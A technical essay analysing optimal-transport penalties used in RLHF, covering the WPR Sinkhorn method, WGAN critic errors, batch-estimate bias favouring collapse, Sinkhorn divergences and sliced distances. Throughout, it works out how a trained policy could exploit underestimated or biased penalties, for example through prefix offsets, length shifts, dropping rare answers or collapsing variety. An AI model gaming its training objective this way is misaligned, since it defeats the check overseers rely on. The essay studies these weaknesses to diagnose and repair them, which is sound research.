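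A KL estimate that stays far below zero is certainly too low. But the published curves plot the reward and the KL estimate separately, so they don't establish that this error raised the training objective. Measuring the gap between the bound and a more accurate estimate of the log-probability during such a run would help distinguish drift from exploitation.

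## A Sinkhorn penalty on next-token distributions

A KL penalty in the reward subtracts β times the log-ratio for each token the policy generates. Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), a method from Na and colleagues, also subtracts a penalty for each token, but replaces the log-ratio with a term computed from an optimal-transport problem. This term should be lower for swaps between similar words. It's uncertain whether the published settings achieve this. On one of the two main datasets, the calculation stops after ten iterations, which, at the word distances the paper reports, gives something close to an ordinary KL penalty.

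### From distances to a price per token

The transport problem compares the policy's next-token distribution, p, with the reference model's, q, after the same prefix (the prompt plus the response so far). The cost C(i, j) is the straight-line distance between the vectors for tokens i and j in the reference model's embedding table, which stays frozen during training.

Instead of the cheapest plan, WPR looks for the plan P that minimises

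total cost of P − (1/λ) · entropy of P

The entropy term favours plans that spread probability over many routes, and a larger λ means less of this smoothing. The best plan always has the form u(i) · K(i, j) · v(j), where K(i, j) = e^(−λ·C(i, j)). The matrix K, known as the kernel, has entries near 1 for tokens that are close together and near 0 for tokens that are far apart. Sinkhorn iterations find u and v. They start with every v equal to 1 and repeat two steps:

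u = p / (K v)

v = q / (Kᵀ u)

The step for u rescales the plan's rows to match the policy, and the step for v rescales its columns to match the reference. Each step partly undoes the other, so the code alternates between them until u and v converge.

The potential of token i is then φ(i) = log u(i) / λ. Differences between potentials show how much the distance would grow if a little probability moved from one token to another. In the example with "cat", "kitten" and "table", without smoothing, the potential of "table" is 1.0 higher than that of "cat" under the policy that prefers "table". Under the policy that prefers "kitten", the potential of "kitten" is only 0.2 higher than that of "cat". These gaps are the transport costs between the words. WPR subtracts β · φ(y) from the reward for each generated token y, and PPO trains the policy on the result. *Fast Computation of Wasserstein Barycenters*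 (Cuturi and Doucet, 2013) justifies this by proving that, for the unsmoothed distance, any optimal set of potentials gives a valid slope with respect to the probabilities.

A full kernel would need an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Na and colleagues therefore keep only the entries for each token's 512 nearest neighbours and set the rest to zero, which is equivalent to giving those pairs an infinite transport cost. At each position they also keep only the 128 most probable tokens of each model, plus the token the policy generated, and pool the remaining probability into one dummy entry. They set λ to 100 and ran 10 iterations on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarise, and up to 50 on HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues. The penalty added 2.5% to training time and about 15 gigabytes to peak memory.

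### Reported results

Na and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare responses from models trained with WPR and models trained with a KL penalty. They chose β for each penalty from the same eight values.

| Model and task | WPR's win rate against KL |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, TL;DR | 0.608 |
| Gemma-2B, HH-RLHF | 0.616 |
| Gemma-7B, TL;DR | 0.532 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, HH-RLHF | 0.560 |

Each win rate for Gemma-2B averages five rounds of 50 prompts. With 250 comparisons, a win rate typically varies by about 0.03 by chance, so these two results are clearly above one half. They don't measure how much the outcome would vary across training runs.

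WPR also did slightly better than KL at programming, where the reward came from running the code. CodeGemma-7B solved 8.79% of 5,000 test problems after training with WPR and 8.32% after training with KL, a difference of about 24 problems.

These results all measure response quality and do not test for exploitation, which would require comparing the estimated penalty with a more accurate one throughout training. The weaknesses described below follow from the method's definition and settings, and Na and colleagues report no run in which a policy exploited one.

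### Cheap swaps and the pooled tail

Tokens can have similar vectors without having similar meanings. *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models* (Davoodi, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses token distances to decide which tokens a model may sample, and takes nearby vectors to indicate similar semantic or syntactic roles. "Increase" and "decrease" have the same syntactic role, as do any two digits. Suppose "increase" and "decrease" were 0.5 apart, where a typical distance is 3.6. Moving 0.8 of the probability from one to the other would have a transport cost of 0.4 instead of 2.9, so the penalty would do little to prevent the shift if the reward model happened to score the wrong word higher. The penalty is an underestimate here only if the designer meant the costs to reflect meaning rather than distance in the embedding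 table.

Such close pairs seem to be rare. *LLaCO* (2026) measured the angles between token vectors in several pretrained models and found that at least about 95% of pairs were nearly at right angles. The programming result is also mildly reassuring, because a wrong digit or operator usually makes a program fail. But the reward in that experiment came from running the code, so the policy had little to gain from a wrong swap.

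Moving probability from one pooled token to another doesn't change the estimated distance, because the pooled entry records only the total. This holds as long as none of the tokens involved enters either model's top 128. The pool contains very little probability when the policy strongly favours a few next tokens, but it may contain several per cent at an open-ended position.

During training, a policy could gain almost nothing from this. The generator sampled only from the policy's 50 most probable tokens, so tokens in the pool never appeared in a response and never received a reward. If one had appeared, the code would have given it its own entry. This gap in the penalty matters more after training if someone samples from the model without a cutoff, because the samples can then come from a part of the distribution that neither the reward nor the penalty acted on. The cutoff also creates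 a separate problem, since top-k sampling can make a penalty based on log-ratios negative.

### Payments for reaching a prefix

WPR subtracts only part of the distance. At a single prefix, the smoothed distance equals

average of φ under p + average of ψ under q − 1/λ

where ψ = log v / λ is a second set of potentials, which belongs to the reference's side of the problem. Na and colleagues keep the average of φ and drop the rest as a constant. The last term is constant, but the average of ψ changes whenever the policy does.

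The omission is harmless at a single fixed prefix, because φ alone gives the gradient of the full distance. But a response passes through many prefixes, which depend on the policy's earlier tokens. PPO credits each token with the penalties that come after it, so it would need the full distance at later positions to credit earlier tokens correctly.

The size of the missing part is arbitrary. Adding a number t to every φ and subtracting it from every ψ leaves the distance unchanged, so the potentials are determined only up to an added constant. Cuturi and Doucet fix this constant by making the potentials sum to zero. The WPR formula does not, so the constant depends on where the iterations started and on the two distributions at that prefix.

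For example, suppose the policy matches the reference exactly at two prefixes, so the true distance is zero at both. Every φ is 0 at the first prefix, while at the second every φ is 2 and every ψ is −2. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0 at the first prefix and 0.1 at the second. A policy that steers its responses towards the first prefix gains 0.1 without getting closer to the reference.

The same error can affect output length. If φ averages below zero, additional tokens add to the reward, and if it averages above zero, stopping early avoids further penalty. A discriminator's score at every step can similarly favour longer or shorter episodes. Na and colleagues argue that the added constant doesn't depend on the policy and can be ignored, which is true for a fixed prefix but not for the choice between prefixes.

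Their measurements suggest that these offsets did not dominate. During training on TL;DR, the WPR penalty had a correlation of 0.917 with the KL penalty, so the two shared about 84% of their variance. Large offsets unrelated to KL would have lowered the correlation. The remaining 16% could include smaller offsets and any real effect of word similarity.

A simple fix would be to subtract the reference's average potential at each position. The penalty would then be φ(y) minus the average of φ under q, so the unknown constant would cancel. Without smoothing, and with a cost function that is a true distance, the potentials can be chosen so that ψ = −φ, and the average of the corrected penalty is exactly the transport distance. The code already has both distributions, so this would add negligible computation.

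### What ten iterations return

A potential gives the slope of the distance only after u and v have converged. How long that takes depends on λ times the distance between tokens, which is large here. Na and colleagues measured an average distance between the ten most probable next tokens of 3.593 for a model trained with WPR and 3.781 for one trained with KL. At λ = 100, a distance of 3.6 gives a kernel entry of e^(−360), or about 10^(−156).

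In an example with a two-word vocabulary, the reference gives the words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy reverses them. The table shows the potential of the word that gained probability minus that of the other word.

| Distance between the words | Gap after 10 iterations | Gap once settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3.6 | 0.42 | 3.62 |

For close words, ten iterations are enough. For distant words, the gap grows by about 0.04 per iteration and would need more than 80 iterations to reach its correct value, so after ten it is nearly nine times too low. The penalty for moving to the distant word should be about 16 times the penalty for moving to the close one, but the code makes it only about twice as large. Raising β would multiply both penalties and leave that ratio unchanged, which is the same problem as with policy C in the opening example.

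Ordinary computer arithmetic makes the problem worse. Single precision can't represent positive numbers below about 10^(−45), so at λ = 100 the kernel entry for any distance above about 1.03 becomes zero. *Supervised Optimal Transport* (2022) points out that an entry lost this way acts as an infinite cost. The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), by Peyré and Cuturi, warns that Sinkhorn iterations fail numerically when the smoothing is small compared with the costs, and recommends working with logarithms. *Annealed Sinkhorn with Momentum* (2026) works through a case where the weights vanish even in double precision, and subtracts the largest logarithm before exponentiating to avoid dividing zero by zero. Logarithms would preserve an entry of e^(−360), but they wouldn't reduce the number of iterations.

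If every entry between different tokens is zero, the kernel is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The iterations then have a simple solution. In the first round u = p and v = q/p. In the second, u = p²/q and v = q²/p². After n rounds u = pⁿ/qⁿ⁻¹, so the potential is

φ = [log p + (n − 1) · log(p/q)] / λ

This formula contains no distances. With n = 10, λ = 100 and β = 0.05, the code subtracts 0.0045 for each unit of log-ratio, while the KL baseline on TL;DR subtracted 0.005. By this calculation, WPR was almost the same as the KL penalty it was meant to replace.

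The extra log p has a small effect. It averages to minus the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, so the penalty is negative even when the policy equals the reference, and more negative when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. For an entropy of 3, this gives a bonus of 0.0015 per token, or 0.3 over 200 tokens. The bonus would favour long and open-ended responses, though how much it matters depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

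A policy can therefore lower its penalty by moving away from the reference, even if the proxy reward is constant. At a single position, the distribution with the lowest penalty is the reference's probabilities raised to the power (n − 1)/n and rescaled, where n is the number of Sinkhorn iterations. The power is 0.9 for ten iterations and 0.8 for five, and both make the distribution flatter than the reference.

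### How well the identity-kernel formula fits the results

The correlation of 0.917 is what one would expect if WPR were mostly a KL penalty. Changing the distances also had little effect. Cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, gave a win rate of 0.644 against KL, compared with 0.608 for the default. Vectors at right angles have a cosine distance of 1 and a kernel entry of e^(−100), so with either distance the kernel entries for most pairs would be practically those of the identity matrix. Training Gemma-2B with distances from Gemma-7B gave 0.556, and keeping 256 neighbours instead of 512 gave 0.572. Each win rate comes from 250 comparisons, so these differences could all be due to chance.

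Other results fit the formula poorly. If Na and colleagues left β at 0.05 when they varied the other settings, the formula implies the following weights on the log-ratio.

| Setting on TL;DR | Implied weight on the log-ratio | Win rate against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Default: λ = 100, 10 iterations | 0.0045 | 0.608 |
| λ = 200 | 0.0023 | 0.612 |
| 5 iterations | 0.0020 | 0.328 |
| λ = 50 | 0.0090 | 0.564 |
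| 30 iterations | 0.0145 | 0.536 |
| λ = 10 | 0.0450 | 0.552 |

The run with λ = 200 and the run stopped after five iterations should have had nearly the same penalty, but one model did better than the KL baseline and the other did much worse. The bonus for spreading probability is twice as large with five iterations, which may explain part of the gap but hardly all of it. The result for λ = 10 is also surprising, because a KL penalty nine times as strong as the baseline's should have kept the policy much closer to its starting point. At that setting, though, the entries are around e^(−36), which single precision can represent, so real transport may have begun within ten iterations.

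Na and colleagues attribute the drop at five iterations to insufficient convergence. This result resembles exploitation more than any other in the paper, because a penalty that is too low for distant words, or that rewards flatter distributions, would let the policy drift in ways the penalty should prevent and make its responses worse. However, the paper does not report the proxy reward or a converged penalty for that run, and a badly tuned penalty could also produce poor responses.

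WPR's advantage over KL is also hard to explain if the two penalties were nearly the same. On HH-RLHF, 50 iterations at β = 0.0005 imply a weight of about 0.00025, a quarter of the KL baseline's 0.001. The search for the KL baseline included weaker penalties, 0.0005 and 0.0001, but 0.001 was still selected. Penalty strength therefore probably doesn't explain WPR's win on either dataset, though differences between training runs could.

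There is also direct evidence that the penalty responds to meaning. Na and colleagues computed BERTScore, a measure of semantic similarity, for each pair of responses from the trained model and the reference. A lower WPR penalty went with greater similarity, with a correlation of 0.216 on TL;DR and 0.175 on HH-RLHF, against 0.173 and 0.017 for KL. These correlations are weak, as WPR explains less than 5% of the variation, but the difference from KL on HH-RLHF is considerable. In a response about fairs in Massachusetts, the KL penalty was large and the WPR penalty small where the policy had chosen a related word, while the WPR penalty was large where the policy shifted towards unrelated words, though this is only one example. WPR-trained models also choose among more closely related words, at an average distance of 3.593 against 3.781, which suggests an effect of meaning, although the difference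 is only 5%.

A few very close pairs of tokens could reconcile this evidence with the calculation, and an average distance of 3.6 doesn't rule them out. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) measured the distances between vocabulary vectors in several language models and found that they ranged down to zero in Llama, Olmo and Mistral. If Gemma's vocabulary is similar, some kernel entries don't vanish, and the penalty is smaller for swaps between near-duplicates but treats every other swap much as KL would. The policy could then move to a completely unrelated word with little more penalty than for a loosely related one.

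### Convergence and the small constants

Na and colleagues plotted how much the potentials changed between iterations on HH-RLHF, and the changes shrank toward zero. With an exact identity kernel, the potential would instead grow by log(p/q)/λ at every iteration, without end, unless the two probabilities were equal. The plot therefore seems to rule out the formula.

Small constants in the code could also stop the growth. Na and colleagues add them to the denominators and inside the logarithms to avoid dividing by zero, but do not give their sizes. If the constant in the denominators is 10^(−8) and the kernel is the identity, the potential of a token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 levels off at about 0.18, and a token with a log-ratio of 2 gets close to its limit within ten rounds. The iterations then settle on a value that comes from the constant and has nothing to do with the distances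 between words.

This would be a more serious weakness than any discount for similar words. Once a token's potential is near its limit, the policy can raise that token's probability further with almost no increase in the penalty. At β = 0.05, the penalty could never exceed about 0.009 per token, however large the log-ratio, whereas the KL baseline adds 0.005 for every unit of log-ratio. A slightly overrated response that was not worth producing under KL could then become worth producing. A limit of this kind would also explain why Na and colleagues found a slope of only 0.579 when they fitted a line to the WPR penalty plotted against the KL penalty, each multiplied by its own β. Without a limit, the formula predicts a slope closer to 0.9.

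The paper's proof of convergence doesn't apply here because it requires every kernel entry to be positive, and the restriction to 512 neighbours sets most of them to zero. If the policy raises a token's probability and the reference has too little probability on that token's neighbours, no valid transport plan exists, so the iterations can't converge to one. The pooled entry might avoid this problem, depending on the transport cost into and out of the pool, which the paper doesn't specify.

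### Cost scaling and the sign of the potential

The calculation assumes that the code uses the distances as the paper reports them. If the code first divided them by a large number, the kernel would no longer be close to the identity, and ten iterations might be enough. Dividing by the largest distance probably wouldn't be enough, because a typical entry would still be smaller than e^(−50). Na and colleagues' published instructions for running the code list options for β, the number of iterations and both truncations, and the example command matches the settings in the paper. They list no option for λ or for rescaling the costs, so it is unclear whether the code rescales them.

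The sign of the potential is also inconsistent in the paper. The appendix defines u as e^(λφ), which makes the potential log u / λ, but the proposition that follows and the algorithm based on it give −log u / λ. *Computational Optimal Transport* uses the positive sign, while Cuturi and Doucet, whom the paper cites for the proposition, use the negative one. The positive sign is correct under the definitions used here. Code that subtracted the negative version from the reward would reward the policy for moving away from the reference, and would do so more strongly as β increased.

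The training runs probably used the correct sign. The reported penalty rises with the KL penalty, whereas it would fall if the sign were reversed. A policy trained with the reversed sign would also be unlikely to produce better responses than the KL baseline. Still, a mistake in the written formula could mislead anyone who implements the method from the paper.

Counting the nonzero kernel entries between different tokens would show whether distances can affect the penalty at all. It would be more informative to shuffle the embedding table, so that each token gets another token's vector, and train again. If the win rate and the penalties stayed the same, the method's advantage over KL would have to come from something other than the similarity between words.

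## Wasserstein GANs: inaccurate critics and batch estimates that favour collapse

WPR uses complete next-token distributions, which both language models already output. A penalty on whole responses has to rely on samples. The code can either train a critic on those samples or treat one batch from each model as the whole distribution and solve the transport problem between the two batches. Researchers have measured the errors of both methods, mostly for Wasserstein generative adversarial networks (WGANs), which produce images. Critics can be wrong by large factors that change from one pair of distributions to the next. Batch estimates err more predictably, but their error makes a less varied policy score as closer to the reference.

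### How a WGAN trains its critic

A WGAN consists of a generator, which turns random noise into images, and a critic, which scores images. The gap between the critic's average scores for generated and real images estimates the transport distance between the two sets of images, provided the critic's slope never exceeds 1. This transport distance is normally based on the straight-line distance between the pixel values of individual images. Training alternates between updating the critic a few times to widen the gap and updating the generator once to narrow it.

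An ordinary network's slope can exceed the limit. The most common remedy, the gradient penalty, measures the critic's slope at random points on the lines between generated and real images. It then subtracts w · (slope − 1)² from the critic's objective, usually with w = 10. This discourages slopes above 1 but doesn't prevent them.

For two single points a distance L apart, a critic with slope s between them has the objective s · L − w · (s − 1)², which is highest at s = 1 + L/(2w). The gap between the scores is L · (1 + L/(2w)). At L = 30 and w = 10 the gap is 75, two and a half times the true distance, even though the critic has trained perfectly. A critic that breaks the slope limit therefore no longer gives a lower bound on the true distance.

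### Measured errors in critics

Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, tested critics on pairs of image distributions with known distances between them. They took images from a trained generator and built a scoring function with slope 1 out of either one or 16 funnel shapes. They then moved each image some distance down the function's slope. No other way of turning the first distribution into the second has a smaller average distance, so the average distance they moved the images is the true transport distance.

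The table compares this distance with the estimates from two kinds of critic. Spectral normalisation limits the critic's slope by rescaling each of its layers. The last column shows the two-point formula applied to the true distance.

| Image pair | True distance | Gradient penalty | Spectral normalisation | Two-point formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 1 funnel | 29.66 | 66.25 | 20.44 | 73.6 |
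| CIFAR-10, 16 funnels | 18.82 | 36.16 | 13.26 | 36.5 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces), 1 funnel | 58.24 | 212.07 | 178.77 | 227.8 |
| CelebA, 16 funnels | 29.78 | 64.38 | 78.77 | 74.1 |

The formula comes within about 15% of every gradient-penalty estimate, so the soft slope limit probably explains most of the error. This error would make the penalty too high for large moves, but only 5% too high at a distance of 1. Spectral normalisation is less predictable. Its estimates for the first and last pairs differ by a factor of nearly four, although the true distances are almost the same, so a developer who tuned β on one pair would have badly mistuned it for the other.

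Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, found errors in the opposite direction. They computed an exact distance of 41.21 between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then trained a critic with a gradient penalty for 300,000 updates, using batches of 64 images. In ordinary WGAN training, a critic typically gets at most ten updates before the generator changes.

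To allow for slopes above 1, they divided the critic's estimate by the steepest slope they found. The normalised estimate was an order of magnitude below 41.21. It stayed far too low when they varied the batch size, learning rate, architecture and strength of the gradient penalty. A more thorough search could only have found a steeper slope, which would have lowered the estimate further.

This result may overstate how much a critic would miss in a policy. Because the estimate is divided by the steepest slope, one steep spot can shrink the whole estimate. Both image sets also came from CIFAR-10. If Stanczuk and colleagues split the images at random, the two sets represent nearly the same distribution, and most of the 41.21 reflects which images landed in which set. A critic would have to memorise individual images to measure that, and a penalty on a policy shouldn't depend on such chance differences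 between samples.

Their second experiment avoids the memorisation problem. They trained a WGAN on eight clusters of points in two dimensions, where 1,000 samples are enough to compute the distance accurately. By the end of training, the true distance was 6.92 times the normalised loss. Both were small by then, but errors at short distances matter because a penalised policy also starts close to its reference.

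An inaccurate estimate can still train a good generator, because the generator's updates depend only on the critic's gradient, which shows how to change each image. On the image pairs, Korotin and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 between the gradient-penalty critic's gradient and the correct gradient, where 1 means the same direction. With spectral normalisation, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.42. On artificial distributions in 128 dimensions, the gradient-penalty critic's similarity fell from 0.92 with four funnels to 0.56 with 256.

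These results are only partly reassuring for language models. Text consists of discrete tokens, so training can't follow a critic's gradient into a response as it can into an image's pixels. Reinforcement learning instead uses the critic's score for each complete response. A critic with a good gradient should rank similar responses correctly, but it might still misjudge how far apart two very different responses are.

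### Flat regions and small critics

A critic is flat wherever it gives different responses the same score. Moving probability among those responses doesn't change the estimated penalty, so a policy can exploit any difference in their proxy rewards. Some critics are flat by design, such as those whose last layer limits scores to between −1 and 1. The scores of two responses then can't differ by more than 2. At β = 0.05, moving from one response to another adds at most 0.1 to the penalty, so any response with a reward more than 0.1 higher is worth producing, however far it is from the reference. Korotin and colleagues removed such a layer from their critics after finding that critics with it learned almost nothing about the correct gradient.

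The gradient penalty can leave flat regions too, because it constrains the critic's slope only on the lines between current samples. Training could move the policy into a region where the critic is flat, or where it wrongly gives strange responses the same scores as typical reference responses. The optimal-transport penalty would stay too low there unless later updates corrected the critic.

A critic of limited size can also miss a loss of variety. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) consider all critics with N parameters and scores between 0 and 1. They prove that none of these critics can find a gap larger than ε between a distribution and a random sample of about N/ε² outcomes from it, ignoring constants and logarithms. If a generator produced only those outcomes, its average score would therefore be within ε of the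 full distribution's under every such critic. Training the critic on more data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the number of outcomes is about 100 million, so the theorem doesn't show that a generator could avoid detection with only a few images. For a language model, the same argument applies to a policy that has one fixed response per prompt, each drawn once from the reference, provided there are about N/ε² prompts. Few training sets have 100 million prompts, but if the critic is a single layer with 4,000 weights on top of a frozen encoder, the number needed is about 400,000. A policy could then collapse to a single response on every prompt without the critic detecting it.

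Larger critics detect more differences but need more samples, a trade-off that *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) analyses. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes examples in which the gap found by even a limited critic provably approximates the transport distance, as long as some generator can match the data exactly. A policy that starts as a copy of its reference meets that condition, but the examples involve particular kinds of generator and critic.

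Na and colleagues mention in a footnote that they tried a critic-based penalty, which seems to be the only reported trial of one in RLHF. They called the regularisation "insufficient", which is consistent with the critic underestimating the distance but doesn't show that the language model exploited its errors. Their main argument for Sinkhorn iterations was practical, because they needed a distance for next-token distributions after many different prefixes and the iterations compute each one directly. A single critic would have to generalise across all those prefixes, often after training on each one only once or twice, which makes underestimation plausible. They could have tested for it by solving the transport problem for a few prefixes and comparing the results with the critic's estimates.

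### Why batch estimates favour collapse

Solving the transport problem between two batches needs no critic, but the estimated distance is too high on average, because chance differences between the batches add to any real difference between the distributions. Arora and colleagues give a high-dimensional example in which a typical outcome has length about 1. The estimated distance between two batches from the same distribution stays above 1 unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension.

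This overestimate is smaller for policies with less variety, so it changes how policies rank. Suppose responses correspond to points in 20 dimensions. The reference is a standard Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, and the policy is a Gaussian with the same centre but a different spread. The code draws one response from each and uses the distance between them as its estimate.

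| Policy's standard deviation | True distance | Average estimate from one response each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the reference) | 0 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 0 (always the central response) | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Two independent draws from the reference are 6.2 apart on average, but a draw from the reference is only 4.4 from the centre. The estimate is therefore lowest for the policy that has collapsed completely. For that policy, 4.4 is the correct distance. But subtracting 6.2 from every estimate, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, gives the collapsed policy a penalty of −1.8 instead of 4.4. Collapse could improve the training objective even if the proxy reward were the same for every response.

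The problem remains with eight responses per prompt, a common number in reinforcement learning. Any transport plan between two batches of eight must match each response to responses in the other batch, and even the nearest of eight fresh draws is about 5.0 away on average. The estimated distance from the reference to itself is therefore still at least about 5.0, while the estimated distance from the central response to the reference is still 4.4.

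Stanczuk and colleagues found the same effect with real images. They measured how far a batch of real CelebA faces was from a batch that repeated the average face, a batch of k-medians centres, and a second batch of real faces. K-medians clustering chooses k images that minimise the average distance from each image in the data to its nearest centre. The distance was 47.91 for the average face, 39.44 for the k-medians centres, and more than either for the second batch of real faces. A generator that reproduced the data perfectly would therefore have scored worse than one that always produced the same blurred face. With Gaussian data, a single central point scored better than real samples in more than about 15 dimensions.

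They also prove that the k-medians centres, weighted by cluster size, have the smallest transport distance to the data of any distribution restricted to k outcomes. This helps to explain the result, since a batch of size k can contain at most k different images. The proof doesn't exactly describe training, which compares the generator with fresh batches of data instead of the whole data set.

The error shrinks extremely slowly as the number of samples grows. Stanczuk and colleagues measured the distance between pairs of batches from the same 20-dimensional Gaussian, with up to 10,000 samples in each. By extrapolating the trend, they estimated that reducing the error to 0.1 would take over 10²⁰ samples, and to 0.01 over 10⁴⁰. They chose 20 dimensions because other researchers had estimated that common image data sets vary in roughly that many independent ways. In general, the error shrinks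 like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions, so at d = 20, halving it takes about a million times as many samples.

### Biased gradients and rare responses

The same bias affects the updates. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, prove this for distributions with only two outcomes. Suppose the reference gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and moving from one to the other costs 1. If the policy gives B with probability θ, the true distance is the difference between θ and 0.4. But with a single response from the reference, the average estimate is

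0.4 · (1 − θ) + 0.6 · θ = 0.4 + 0.2 · θ

The estimate is lowest at θ = 0, where the policy never gives B. When θ is below 0.4, raising it reduces the true distance but increases the estimate. An update that reduces the estimate therefore lowers θ and increases the true distance.

With eight reference responses, a policy that minimised the estimate would come close to the correct 40%, but it would still stop giving rare answers. If the reference gives B less than about 8.3% of the time, more than half of all batches of eight contain no B, and the estimate is lowest for a policy that never gives it. With 64 responses, the threshold falls to about 1.1%. A policy could therefore lower its estimated penalty by never giving a legitimate but unusual kind of answer, although a reward for giving it could outweigh this.

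Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for any number of samples, there is a pair of two-outcome distributions for which the average gradient is wrong by at least 0.27, and a reference distribution with real variety for which a policy with no variety minimises the estimate. For any one pair of distributions, though, the bias can still shrink as the number of samples grows.

They also trained a model on a distribution over the values 0, 1 and 10, forcing the model to give 1 and 10 equal probability. With one sample per update, the model put most of its probability on 0. Its true transport distance from the target was higher than that of the model with the lowest KL divergence, which ignores the distances between values.

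### Repairs and their limits

Subtracting self-distances can remove the advantage of collapse. The Sinkhorn divergence does this with a smoothed transport distance, OT:

S(p, q) = OT(p, q) − ½ · OT(p, p) − ½ · OT(q, q)

Smoothing makes this correction necessary even when the code has the complete distributions. *Sinkhorn Divergences for Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2019) points out that, with the usual form of smoothing, some other distribution always has a lower smoothed distance to the reference than the reference has to itself. The textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) says that the smoothed distance approaches the average cost between independent draws when smoothing is very heavy. This average is the one-response estimate in the Gaussian example, so heavy smoothing favours collapse to the same extent.

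WPR doesn't have this particular bias, since its entropy term favours flatter policies instead of collapsed ones.

*Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (2018) made the theoretical case for the correction, and recent work on generative models, such as *Sinkhorn-Drifting Generative Models* (2026), uses it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. *Computational Optimal Transport* shows that it can't be negative if, for any set of outcomes, the matrix with entries e^(−c/ε) has no negative eigenvalues, where c is the cost and ε is the amount of smoothing. Straight-line distances satisfy this condition. Costs from a learned model of text similarity might not, so the penalty could go negative.

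With very heavy smoothing, the Sinkhorn divergence becomes half the energy distance, which is

2 · (average distance between p and q) − (average distance within p) − (average distance within q)

Bellemare and colleagues recommend the energy distance because its gradient is correct on average when estimated from sampled reference responses. In the Gaussian example, its minimum is in the right place, but it only weakly penalises a partial loss of variety. Sampling can also spoil the correction if the code includes each response's zero distance to itself when averaging distances within a batch, which makes the average too low.

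| Policy's standard deviation | True distance | Half the energy distance | Average estimate from eight responses each, zeros included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Losing a fifth of the spread adds only 0.04 to the corrected penalty, although the true distance is 0.93. A slight gain in proxy reward could therefore outweigh the penalty for a noticeable loss of variety. Raising β would strengthen the penalty at every spread, but the first losses would still add little compared with later ones. With the zeros included, the estimate is lowest at a standard deviation of about 0.79, so minimising it would reduce the policy's spread by about a fifth even without a reward. Leaving out the zeros fixes this error.

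The Sinkhorn divergence has a similar problem when there is little smoothing. A batch's distance to itself is then close to zero, so subtracting it corrects almost nothing. Using two independent batches from each model would give a meaningful self-distance, but the code would have to generate twice as many responses.

A larger pool of reference responses is easy to build, because the reference model never changes. But it doesn't remove the advantage of collapse unless the policy's batch grows too. In the Gaussian example, even with unlimited reference responses, eight varied policy responses are at least 5.0 from the reference, while eight copies of the central response are 4.4 away.

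If training reuses a fixed pool of reference responses, a policy with enough capacity could also learn to reproduce the stored responses to each prompt. Arora and colleagues note that a generator that memorises its training examples can similarly have a batch distance near zero while its true distance from the source stays above 1. Fresh reference responses would prevent such memorisation, but they would require running the reference model throughout training.

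### Accurate estimates that produced worse images

A more accurate estimate may not produce a better generator. Stanczuk and colleagues compared a gradient-penalty critic with the c-transform, a method that computes part of the solution directly from each batch instead of enforcing a slope limit. The c-transform estimated the distance between batches of faces very accurately but produced blurry faces that resembled k-medians centres. The gradient-penalty critic was far less accurate, but its faces looked realistic.

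Batch bias could explain the blur, since the c-transform accurately minimised a quantity that is lower for k-medians centres than for real faces. To test whether removing this bias would help, Stanczuk and colleagues replaced the critic with the Sinkhorn divergence, computed for each batch with smoothing between 0.01 and 100. The images remained blurry and lacked variety at every setting. At a smoothing of 100, the divergence between two batches of Gaussian samples was already close to zero with 500 samples, so they argue that sampling error can't be the whole explanation.

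They blame the pixel distance instead. Two photographs of the same person in different lighting can be further apart in pixels than photographs of unrelated things, so even a perfect estimate would measure the wrong quantity. They think WGANs succeed because the critic does not approximate this distance and can learn more useful comparisons. They also cite a large comparison of GAN losses in which none was consistently best, which suggests that settings may explain much of the original success.

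The Sinkhorn runs don't fully separate the effects of a bad distance from those of a bad estimate. With little smoothing, the self-distances correct almost none of the batch bias, and with heavy smoothing, the divergence only weakly penalises a partial loss of variety, as in the Gaussian example. Either problem could contribute to blurry, repetitive images, even if the distance were better than a pixel-based one.

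## Sliced distances and the directions they do not measure

Estimating the full transport distance from small batches creates a bias towards collapse. This is one reason to use a sliced distance instead, because two samples from the same distribution lie much closer together along a single line than in many dimensions.

To penalise a language model this way, the code would first use an encoder to turn each response into a vector x. It then picks a direction, a vector a of length 1, and computes the projection a·x, a single number for each response. It sorts the policy's numbers and the reference's numbers, pairs them in order and averages the squared gaps. If the policy's numbers are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 and the reference's are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.3, the sorted gaps are all 0.1 and the result is 0.01. Sorting gives the cheapest plan on a line, so the code needs neither a solver nor a critic. The squared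 sliced distance averages this result over directions:

SW²(p, q) = average over a of W²(a·p, a·q)

Here W² is the transport distance when the cost of a move is its squared length.

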